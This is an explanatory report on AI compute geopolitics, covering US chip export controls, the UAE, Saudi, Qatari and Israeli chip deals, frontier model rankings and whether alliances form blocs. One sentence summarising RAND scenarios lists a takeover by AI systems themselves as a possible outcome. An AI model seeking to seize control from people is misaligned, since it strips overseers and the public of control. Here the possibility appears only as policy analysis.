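# Compute alliances and the frontier of AI: blocs or many powers?

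## What "multipolar" and "bloc" mean for AI

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make, and governments have begun to bargain with it. In the best-known cases, US agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, a country obtains advanced AI chips in return for investment, energy, land or political alignment. Analysts disagree about where these deals lead. Some expect an American bloc facing a Chinese one. Others expect frontier models, meaning models at or near the best capability available at the time, to spread to middle powers. These are advanced or wealthy countries, other than the United States and China, that have some influence over AI. A third group expects frontier models to stay in the United States and China.

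The terms "multipolar" and "bloc" come from the study of international politics. They don't fit AI well, because a country can have a lot of AI hardware and still be unable to build a leading model.

### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that does an enormous number of multiplications and additions at the same time. A model consists of numbers called weights or parameters. To answer a question, a computer does these calculations on the input and the weights. To train the model, it does the same with trillions of words of text, adjusting the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions.

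A training run of 10^25 operations is large but not extreme. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need almost 800 years to finish the run. Ten thousand would need about a month, provided that fast links connect them, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

Running a finished model also takes many chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word), according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs 35 chips just to hold the weights, and a popular service runs many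 copies.

Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those on the open market, but neither owns a factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all the leading designs. It needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor feed it data, and these come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, controlled by so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

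China is trying to build its own supply chain around Huawei chips. Marina Yue Zhang writes in The Diplomat (2025) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training after failed runs on Huawei's, which it kept mainly for running models.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled good abroad. The government can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled advanced chips in this way since October 2022.

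Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over them under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers goods that foreign firms make with American technology or software. A buyer in Riyadh may therefore need an American licence for chips that never enter the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest controls, notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

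Those controls took effect on 19 November 2026, and they can be read as a list of what a licence can do. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in line with a recent executive order, restored licence requirements for several older lists of countries, which include China and the Gulf monarchies. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters can still ship chips to their own operations in those five countries without a licence, if someone reports the transaction.

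BIS also restricted rented compute. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can still use them over the internet in someone else's data centre. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far too few for the training run described above.

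Licences can permit sales as well as block them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that US House committee records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped." Zhang writes that Washington let the two firms resume limited sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue.

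In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with set terms for each. That May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS has now formally withdrawn it. Without fixed tiers, a country's access depends much more on what it can negotiate.

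### Who builds frontier models in December 2026

American companies lead. *The State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, calls the frontier a "three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

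How far behind China is depends on what one measures. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares scores from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. At that gap, voters prefer the American answer only about 56 times in 100. The gap is wider on harder tests. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers. This widened the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, from 3 points to 12. The leader scored 58 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The gap in hacking skill was wider still. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2% in a British and American government test,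 against an average of 76.2% for top US models.

China is close enough to count as a second frontier developer, though on some of these tests only if "close" is defined generously. No company from a third country is among the leaders in these rankings. Zhang puts Britain, France and South Korea in a separate tier, strong in research and deployment but lacking some of what a frontier model requires.

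### Two questions, four combinations

"Multipolar or bloc?" combines two questions. The first is how many independent developers there are, meaning countries or groups of countries that can build frontier models without another government's permission. The second is whether ties are exclusive, so that a country that takes chips or models from one power must give up dealing with that power's rival. Either answer to one question is compatible with either answer to the other, which gives four combinations.

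| | Partners can deal with both sides | Ties to one side exclude the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Two independent developers** | **Concentrated landscape.** Example: a government rents American models and also runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines. | **Bloc-structured landscape.** Example: "Cold War 2", a RAND scenario in which the United States and China each lock other nations into their own AI. |
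| **Several independent developers** | **Multipolar landscape.** Hypothetical example: France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates each train frontier models and trade with both Washington and Beijing. | **Several developers inside one bloc.** Example: a RAND scenario in which democracies build advanced AI and jointly deny chips to their adversaries. |

The concentrated landscape is the closest match to December 2026. The other three are possibilities.

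A landscape with several developers inside one bloc is hard to classify, because it is multipolar by the number of developers but a bloc by whom they trade with. It is best classed as a looser variety of the bloc-structured landscape, since the frontier is still divided between groups closed to each other's technology. However, if Washington could stop a Japanese laboratory's next training run by refusing a licence, Japan is not an independent developer, and the bloc has only one leader.

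The United States would also struggle to pass this test if it were applied strictly, because it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study that is the source of the table's two scenarios, stresses that Washington does not control the supply chain alone and needs its allies to deny China anything. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. In practice, it depends on whether another government could halt a country's frontier development and would accept the consequences.

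Exclusivity also comes in degrees. The November 2026 controls apply to chips and data centres. A Malaysian operator with American chips needs a licence before it rents large amounts of compute to a Chinese company, but those provisions do not stop another Malaysian firm from buying Huawei chips or running a Chinese model. Malaysia can still hedge, that is, keep ties with both rival powers to avoid depending on one. However, BIS warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. Such measures would affect the state as a whole, as does membership of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping of countries along the chip supply chain.

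### Hosting data centres and controlling development

Data centres can spread across many countries while control over development stays in one or two. On Stanford HAI's map of data centres, the United States has the most and China the second most, with relatively high counts in Canada, Russia, Australia, Brazil and parts of Europe. None of these other places is home to a leading frontier developer, partly because many data centres hold few or no AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of AI chips in public clouds that sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop models, a "Compute South" with enough mainly to run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

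A country may have plenty of the right chips without controlling them. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses a framework from the researchers Singh and Sengupta that separates national control over data, compute, models and norms. A government can control data without controlling models, for example when its law governs the records on a server but a company in California owns the model that processes them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, also considers which company operates the data centre. A state has a legal claim over a data centre on its territory, but its ability to restrict the use of the chips depends on its enforcement power, international agreements and the operator's cooperation.

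The first thing to know about a new data centre is therefore its operator's nationality. Under the exemption in the November controls, an American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, while a local competitor needs one. This should put more American-run capacity abroad without increasing the number of AI developers.

### What published scenarios cover

Pavel and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and wrote eight scenarios for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They chose scenarios for their impact and did not try to pick the most likely ones. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads development or several race closely, and in whether the result strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries,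 weakens both, or never arrives because development halts.

With several actors, the four outcomes are a winning coalition of democracies, "Cold War 2", a "Wild Frontier" in which AGI is cheap and states lose control of it, and a "Corked Bottle" in which a treaty slows everyone after an accident. With one actor in front, the four are American dominance, Chinese dominance, a takeover by the AI systems themselves, and a conflict that China starts, perhaps over Taiwan, because it fears falling permanently behind.

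The map has gaps on the question of alliances. "Cold War 2" has two developers and the "Wild Frontier" may have hundreds, yet both count as decentralised, so the map does not distinguish two developers from five. Neither organising question concerns exclusive ties. Allies appear as helpers in restricting chips or as markets for the two powers to lock in, and in the scenario of Chinese dominance, Beijing wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by providing infrastructure and sharing compute. None of the eight scenarios includes a country with money and spare energy that plays Washington and Beijing against each other. Pavel and colleagues note that quarrels among allies could wreck the democratic coalition, but they do not write that scenario.

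They also mention a ninth possibility, close to the concentrated landscape, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense. They fold it into other scenarios because they think such gains usually favour one side. That is reasonable for a study of American power, but it serves readers in countries such as France or the United Arab Emirates poorly.

Some of this follows from their choice of interviewees, who were mostly AI experts, and they concede that the scenarios may lean towards the technical side as a result. Other RAND work has a similar perspective. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on crisis exercises meant to show how the United States should prepare for an AGI emergency, in which participants work through one under a simulated National Security Advisor.

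## The chips-for-capital deals and who controls the chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all struck chips-for-capital deals with Washington since May 2025. The headline figures are hard to compare because some are the most that the US government is prepared to allow over several years, while others are the quantities licensed for particular buyers. The number of chips that have arrived is lower than either, and governments rarely publish it.

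### The United Arab Emirates

American officials long worried that China could obtain chips through the UAE, so in 2023 Washington extended its chip controls on China to the UAE and other countries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). Much of the suspicion fell on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with ties to Huawei. G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, which allowed a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in April 2024. Some Pentagon officials still doubted that the separation would be complete.

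In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, went to Washington to ask for easier access to Nvidia chips. During the trip the UAE pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure. That is more than two and a half times the country's annual output of roughly $540 billion (Associated Press, *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025).

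The United States and the UAE announced their framework in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. Its best-known numbers come from Hawkins and colleagues, whose sources described a draft that could still change. The draft would have let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027, with one-fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building data centres there. G42 would have received 300,000 chips over three years, which the sources said would have the computing power of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, or three to five H100s per chip. This was about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed G42.

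The framework also included a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with American partners. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the draft's 1.5 million chips would use three of the five gigawatts, though newer chips may draw more power. The UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in American data centres.

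American companies got the first licences. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (October 2025) reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle. In early November, Microsoft disclosed that it had received licences in September for more than 60,000 chips, on top of the 21,000 it had gathered in the UAE under the Biden administration. The day before Microsoft's disclosure, Trump had said of the most advanced chips in a television interview that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States."

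On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By Soliman's measure, they would use about 7% of a gigawatt. The approval depended on what Commerce called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but Soliman complained that the department had published neither these requirements nor a delivery timetable. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* records that the ambassador confirmed a first delivery of Nvidia chips in May 2026, but gives neither the number of chips nor the recipient.

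The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, in what Washington called Operation Epic Fury, and the UAE helped. On 10 July the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the UAE's export status. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's support in the war and its status as a Major Defense Partner as reasons.

The change moved the UAE from country groups flagged for missile and chemical weapons concerns to Country Group A:5, which includes NATO members and other allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export control regimes, and neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group.

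Under BIS's usual enforcement policy at the time, the move would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted some recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) exempts UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. It also exempts eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are exempt too. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS intends to "favorably review" licence applications that involve it.

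News reports described the result as licence-free access for the UAE. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs disputes that description in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, because BIS widened the exceptions to its licensing rules without removing the rules. Both accounts are partly right, since a listed company can import AI chips without a licence but an unlisted Emirati company still needs one.

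In November 2025 Washington limited how many chips G42 could buy. The July 2026 rule sets no quantities and instead restricts who may buy. The exemption for American companies has no end date, but G42's and Core42's expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not define that phrase. It could mean having a U.S. headquarters, having a majority of American shareholders, or meeting some other test that the Commerce Department chooses later.

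Critics in Congress think money changed the policy. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, alleges that officials and entities affiliated with the UAE invested half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration. It lists at least ten later policy actions that benefit the UAE. The timing doesn't prove an exchange, and the defence partnership dates from the Biden administration. Still, if the approval rests partly on personal ties to one president, the next president may see less reason to renew it.

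### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Israel

Humain, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received the same authorisation as G42 on the same day, for up to 35,000 GB300s. Hours earlier Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered about 6% of the plan. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) lists two projects that have followed. One is a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI. The other, which Humain announced with Nvidia in October 2026, involves about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting at the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Saudi Arabia has no list of exempt buyers like the UAE's, and Humain still needs licences.

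Qatar's deal is the newest and has the clearest terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (23 November 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The chips are worth tens of billions of dollars. The department linked the deal to a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States, but did not tie a particular sum to the chips.

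Qatar's deal differs from the July UAE rule, which Morgan Lewis had expected to become the template for other Gulf states. The deal has a ceiling, a split and a final year, while the rule has a list of names and no ceiling.

Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, describes the Qatari order as larger than those that Washington approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. This compares 300,000 chips for all buyers in Qatar with 35,000 each for Humain and G42, leaving out Oracle's licences and Microsoft's 60,000 chips. Between individual companies, Qai's maximum of 100,000 is almost three times G42's first licence. Between countries, Qatar's total is a fifth of the 1.5 million in the UAE draft.

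The same report covers Israel, where Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its chips by 2030, according to the company's 30 November announcement. This is a company's sales plan, with no American ceiling and no pledge of investment by the Israeli state, so the "500,000 combined" in the headline adds a government's limit to a firm's forecast.

| | Ceiling or plan | Share for the national company | Authorised so far | Known deliveries |
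|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UAE** | Up to 500,000 a year to 2027 (draft terms) | One-fifth, 100,000 a year (G42) | More than 60,000 for Microsoft, an unstated number for Oracle and others, up to 35,000 for G42; no licence needed by listed buyers since July 2026 | More than 21,000 at Microsoft by November 2025; a first batch under the new framework by May 2026, size unstated |
| **Saudi Arabia** | No published ceiling; Humain plans 600,000 | No fixed split | Up to 35,000 for Humain | No published figure |
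| **Qatar** | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | One-third, 100,000 in total (Qai) | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full amount | No published figure |
| **Israel** | More than 200,000 by 2030 (company plan) | None | Not a government deal | No published figure |

Qatar's national company, Qai, would get a larger share than the UAE's G42 but fewer chips. Under the draft terms, G42 would receive 300,000 chips by the end of 2027, three times what Qai can receive by the end of 2028. G42's one-fifth share is also less certain than Qai's share, because the July rule does not hold G42 to it. G42 could buy more than a fifth while its exemption lasts, and could be left with much less after April 2027.

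### Owner, operator, customer and supplier

Who controls a chip in Abu Dhabi or Doha depends on several parties, and the deals give them different powers.

The host state has physical control of the data centre. Its police can enter, its grid supplies the power, and in a crisis its soldiers could seize the machines. But a government could seize them only once, because it would receive no further shipments. Soliman points out that advanced chips have only a short period at peak performance before the next generation appears, so a seized data centre would fall behind quickly.

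Operating a data centre gives more control over its chips than owning it does. The Commerce Department's announcement refers to Qatari data centres "operated by U.S. companies", while Dow Jones writes that American companies own them. Commerce's wording is more reliable because the department wrote the terms. That wording would allow a Qatari fund to own the land, the building and even the servers while an American cloud company runs them. The fund would collect the rent and bear the loss if demand fell. The cloud company would hold the administrators' passwords, decide which customers get an account, see how much compute each one uses, and cut off any that broke the rules. Qatar may therefore own a good part of its 200,000 US-operated chips and still have little say over how they are used.

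The customer can be yet another party. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that Google, Microsoft and other American firms were negotiating to buy computing capacity as tenants of the Abu Dhabi campus. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of Humain's new 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips divide as the power does, about 11,000 of the 27,000 would remain for everyone else, including Saudi users. Counting national companies' chips can therefore overstate how much computing a country keeps for its own use. Humain may be acting partly as a landlord, while also learning to run a large cluster.

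G42 has also considered buying chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to Semafor. This would protect it from one company's prices or delays, but all four companies are American, and BIS licenses all of their advanced chips. The alternative outside US control is Chinese chips. *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting by the Russian trade site ServerNews, mentions that Huawei tried to sell the UAE its AI chips. G42 could hardly accept, because it had dropped Huawei to get American chips.

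### Which country's law applies

Under international law, a state can claim authority over data centres on its territory and over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. A data centre in Doha run by an American company is therefore subject to Qatari law and, through its operator, to American law. The United States and China both legally require their companies to answer government requests for data, wherever the companies store it.

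*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, the review of 775 data centres outside the United States, is the main attempt to measure how often operators give a foreign government such a claim. In mid-2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. They followed the links, checked each entry by hand and recorded 26 facts about each project. The resulting dataset covers 123 countries and $360 billion of investment in projects that companies and governments had built or planned. Few projects' chip counts are public, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

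| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, because their projects tend to be larger. They were the only identified operators in 26 countries, compared with eight for Chinese companies, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only five countries, including Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators.

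The headline figure is uncertain because the largest row by number of projects is the one with no known operator. The American share of investment is 48% if none of the unidentified operators are American and 84% if all of them are. The method may also bias the count, because the researchers began with a list of well-known companies that they treated as operators unless a check showed otherwise. The list had ten American companies, twelve Chinese ones and four from the rest of the world, so a regional operator in Brazil or Indonesia was probably easier to miss. The researchers also warn that projects in China are under-reported and that the figures for Chinese operators are likely too low.

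The review's data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before any of the Gulf deals. Those deals fit the pattern. By their terms, American companies would run two-thirds of Qatar's chips and, on the draft figures, four-fifths of the UAE's. The pattern is more deliberate in the Gulf because Washington has made American operators a condition of most of the supply, whereas in the review's sample companies chose where to build and that choice determined the jurisdiction.

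The review also cites a Synergy Research Group estimate that the United States holds 54% of the world's computing capacity. If American companies operate about half of the rest, roughly three-quarters of the world's compute is within reach of American law. This figure is rough because it combines two different measures, but a government that wants to use compute without Washington's permission would face much the same problem if it were off by ten percentage points in either direction.

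American export controls also continue to apply to chips after national companies buy them. G42 cannot pass a server to another Emirati company unless that company has its own exemption or licence, because BIS regulates transfers inside a country as well as shipments between countries. The July exemption leaves in place the separate rules on forbidden uses and users, which apply to every buyer on the list. Morgan Lewis stresses that even a listed company breaks the law if it knows that a shipment will be diverted, and that "knowing" includes being aware that diversion is highly probable.

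### The security terms

The Qatar agreement, like what Commerce called "prior deals with other countries in the region", has requirements on physical access, remote access and know-your-customer checks. BIS is to monitor compliance. Commerce gave no detail on the requirements, so what they involve has to be inferred from other sources.

Physical security is meant to keep the hardware in the building. The UAE is a logistics hub, and BIS acknowledges in its own notice that smuggling networks could use the country's ports and airports to move controlled goods to other countries. A BIS export control officer stationed there works with the Emirati authorities to watch for this. A buyer can show that it still has its chips by letting inspectors count them.

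Remote access is harder to police, because no hardware has to cross a border. The operator has to control who can log in and find out who is behind each account. A Chinese company might rent through a subsidiary in a third country or through a reseller. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 therefore requires data centres to check customers for direct and indirect ownership or control by companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The limit on large-scale rental to Chinese companies should also bind G42, because it is an end-use control and the July exemption did not lift those. The limit still lets Chinese retailers and social media companies rent the chips to run commercial recommendation systems, which BIS does not regard as the same kind of threat.

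G42 has gone further than the published rules require. It is testing a system called a Common Operating Picture, which the embassy says uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's American chips and lets US officials see in real time who is using them. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) dates the system to February 2026 and describes its specifications as American. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, praised it before a congressional committee as a voluntary step. These descriptions come from G42's own government and a US official who favours the deals, and neither explains how the system would catch a customer who lied about its identity at the start.

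If the system works as described, it is also a considerable concession by Abu Dhabi. American officials would know what its national company was doing with its own chips, including any large training run. They could use the threat of withholding the next shipment to stop a run, without needing an off switch. The 2024 partnership with Microsoft had already led to a related commitment, an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that sets binding standards for G42 on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

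All of these terms are mainly meant to establish who uses the chips and where, and above all whether the user is Chinese. The Qatar announcement doesn't limit what Qai may train or how capable a model it may build. It is unclear whether the unpublished terms do, and the answer matters to any country that hopes to become an independent developer.

### What could stop the chips

The first risk to the UAE's supply is that G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 had begun early discussions about letting American companies buy more than half of it, which could preserve its access. A sale might satisfy the condition that G42 become a US company, but it would also put the UAE's national-company chips under American control. The government agencies on the list would then be the only Emirati recipients with their own exemption. G42's other option is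 to apply to BIS again, which could bring new conditions. Either way, G42 has a weaker negotiating position than the eight American companies, which don't face a deadline.

The data centres may be late. The embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), written at the end of October, gives only 200 megawatts for the first part of Stargate UAE and describes it as still to come. The two figures may refer to different parts of the campus. By either figure, the UAE will end the year with at most a tenth of the planned five gigawatts, and the chips cannot run without power.

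War is a more direct threat. ServerNews reported that Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and hit a third in Bahrain, and that Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and their cooling and power equipment is exposed. American ownership did not protect Amazon's data centres and may have been the reason for the attack. The Gulf has plentiful land and energy, but an adversary is within drone range. So far the war has brought the UAE more chips, since its help was part of the case for the July exemption. A second round of fighting could make American companies less willing to put their most valuable hardware there, even if Washington allows it.

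For a few weeks in November 2026, trouble at Nvidia also seemed to threaten the deals. Hancock reported that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had resigned after revelations about his private life, including an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had led the company's sales to governments and knew the Gulf's leaders personally. Soliman told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rested on agreements between governments and would survive, though they might lose momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check its customers more carefully and announce fewer new deals. Commerce nevertheless announced the Qatar agreement within two weeks of the resignation, and by the end of the month Nvidia had reappointed Huang and published its plan for Israel.

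The scandal may matter more in Congress, where it gave new arguments to supporters of several chip-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. They want to attach these bills to the annual defence bill. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, have both called for new controls. Moolenaar objected to G42 as early as 2024, so his opposition predates Nvidia's difficulties.

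New legislation could slow the deliveries, but a president could stop them without it. BIS issued the UAE exemption as a regulation, without a public comment period, and can amend or withdraw it the same way. Under the Qatar deal, the Commerce Department agreed to approve exports up to 2028, so the deal ends just before a new administration takes office in January 2029. G42's exemption will come up for renewal while the officials who granted it are still in office.

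## The view that the deals build rival blocs

G42 gave up Huawei to get American chips. Analysts who expect rival blocs think that many other companies and governments will have to make the same choice, and that few will be able to reverse it later. If they are right, the result will be an American bloc facing a Chinese one.

### How chip access could sort countries into camps

The argument starts with chokepoints in the chip supply chain. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points where a single region holds over 65% of the world market. A country that wants a large AI cluster needs goods from several of these points, and American law applies to most of those goods wherever they are made.

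An export licence turns this control into a bargain that the buyer has to keep renewing. Advanced chips fall behind within a couple of years, so a government that wants to stay near the frontier has to apply again for each generation. It will consider how buying Chinese equipment might affect its next application, even if no clause forbids the purchase.

Washington can also demand that a buyer exclude Chinese firms, as it did with G42. The November 2026 limits on renting compute to Chinese companies extend this demand to a data centre's customers. If enough countries accept such conditions, Huawei will have fewer foreign sales to pay for its next generation of chips, and Chinese developers will have fewer places to rent the chips they cannot import.

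Investment makes the choice hard to undo. A gigawatt campus takes years to build, and its engineers fit the power supply, cooling and networking to a particular make of server. Its programmers learn CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Elcano doubts that CUDA locks anyone in for long, because Chinese developers have shown they can switch chip architectures within months. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after failed training runs on Huawei chips suggests that switching is harder than that, at least for training. The UAE has another reason to stay, because American courts and sanctions can reach whatever it buys or builds in the United States under its investment pledge.

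Governments that have made the same choice then gain from adopting the same rules. If two countries screen investors and check chip customers in the same way, each can approve exports to the other with fewer checks. The UAE's promotion to Country Group A:5 in July 2026 shows what a trusted partner can gain. Countries outside the group face longer waits and more refusals, and some will turn to China. Elcano expects countries outside the American system to end up buying Chinese hardware and adapting to its architectures. For example, a Brazilian company that now needs a licence for Nvidia chips has a new reason to consider buying from Huawei.

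### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the power behind this process in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub gains two kinds of power. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their argument challenged the view, held by many scholars, that trade discourages coercion by making countries depend on each other. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

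AI compute fits the theory closely. Refusing a licence is an example of the chokepoint effect, and the Common Operating Picture, which lets US officials see who is using G42's American chips, is a small panopticon. American officials also use the theory's vocabulary, but they apply it to their opponents. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said "We say no to weaponised dependency," according to Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*.

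Farrell and Newman expected the targets of such pressure to protect themselves by leaving the network or building another. China's supply chain around Huawei is a clear example, but allies can draw the same lesson. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to American nationals (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). Until the department lifted the order, it shut out users in Tokyo as completely as users in Beijing. The theory therefore explains why China would build its own network and how Washington could discipline the members of its group, but it gives much less reason to think that those members will stay.

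### Export conditions as a way to build spheres of influence

The policy writer Anton Leicht asked what this means for middle powers in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He thought neither Washington nor Beijing had decided what winning the AI race would mean. A government that wants military superiority will share its best systems only with a few trusted partners, while one that wants economic dominance will sell as widely as it can and find export controls a nuisance.

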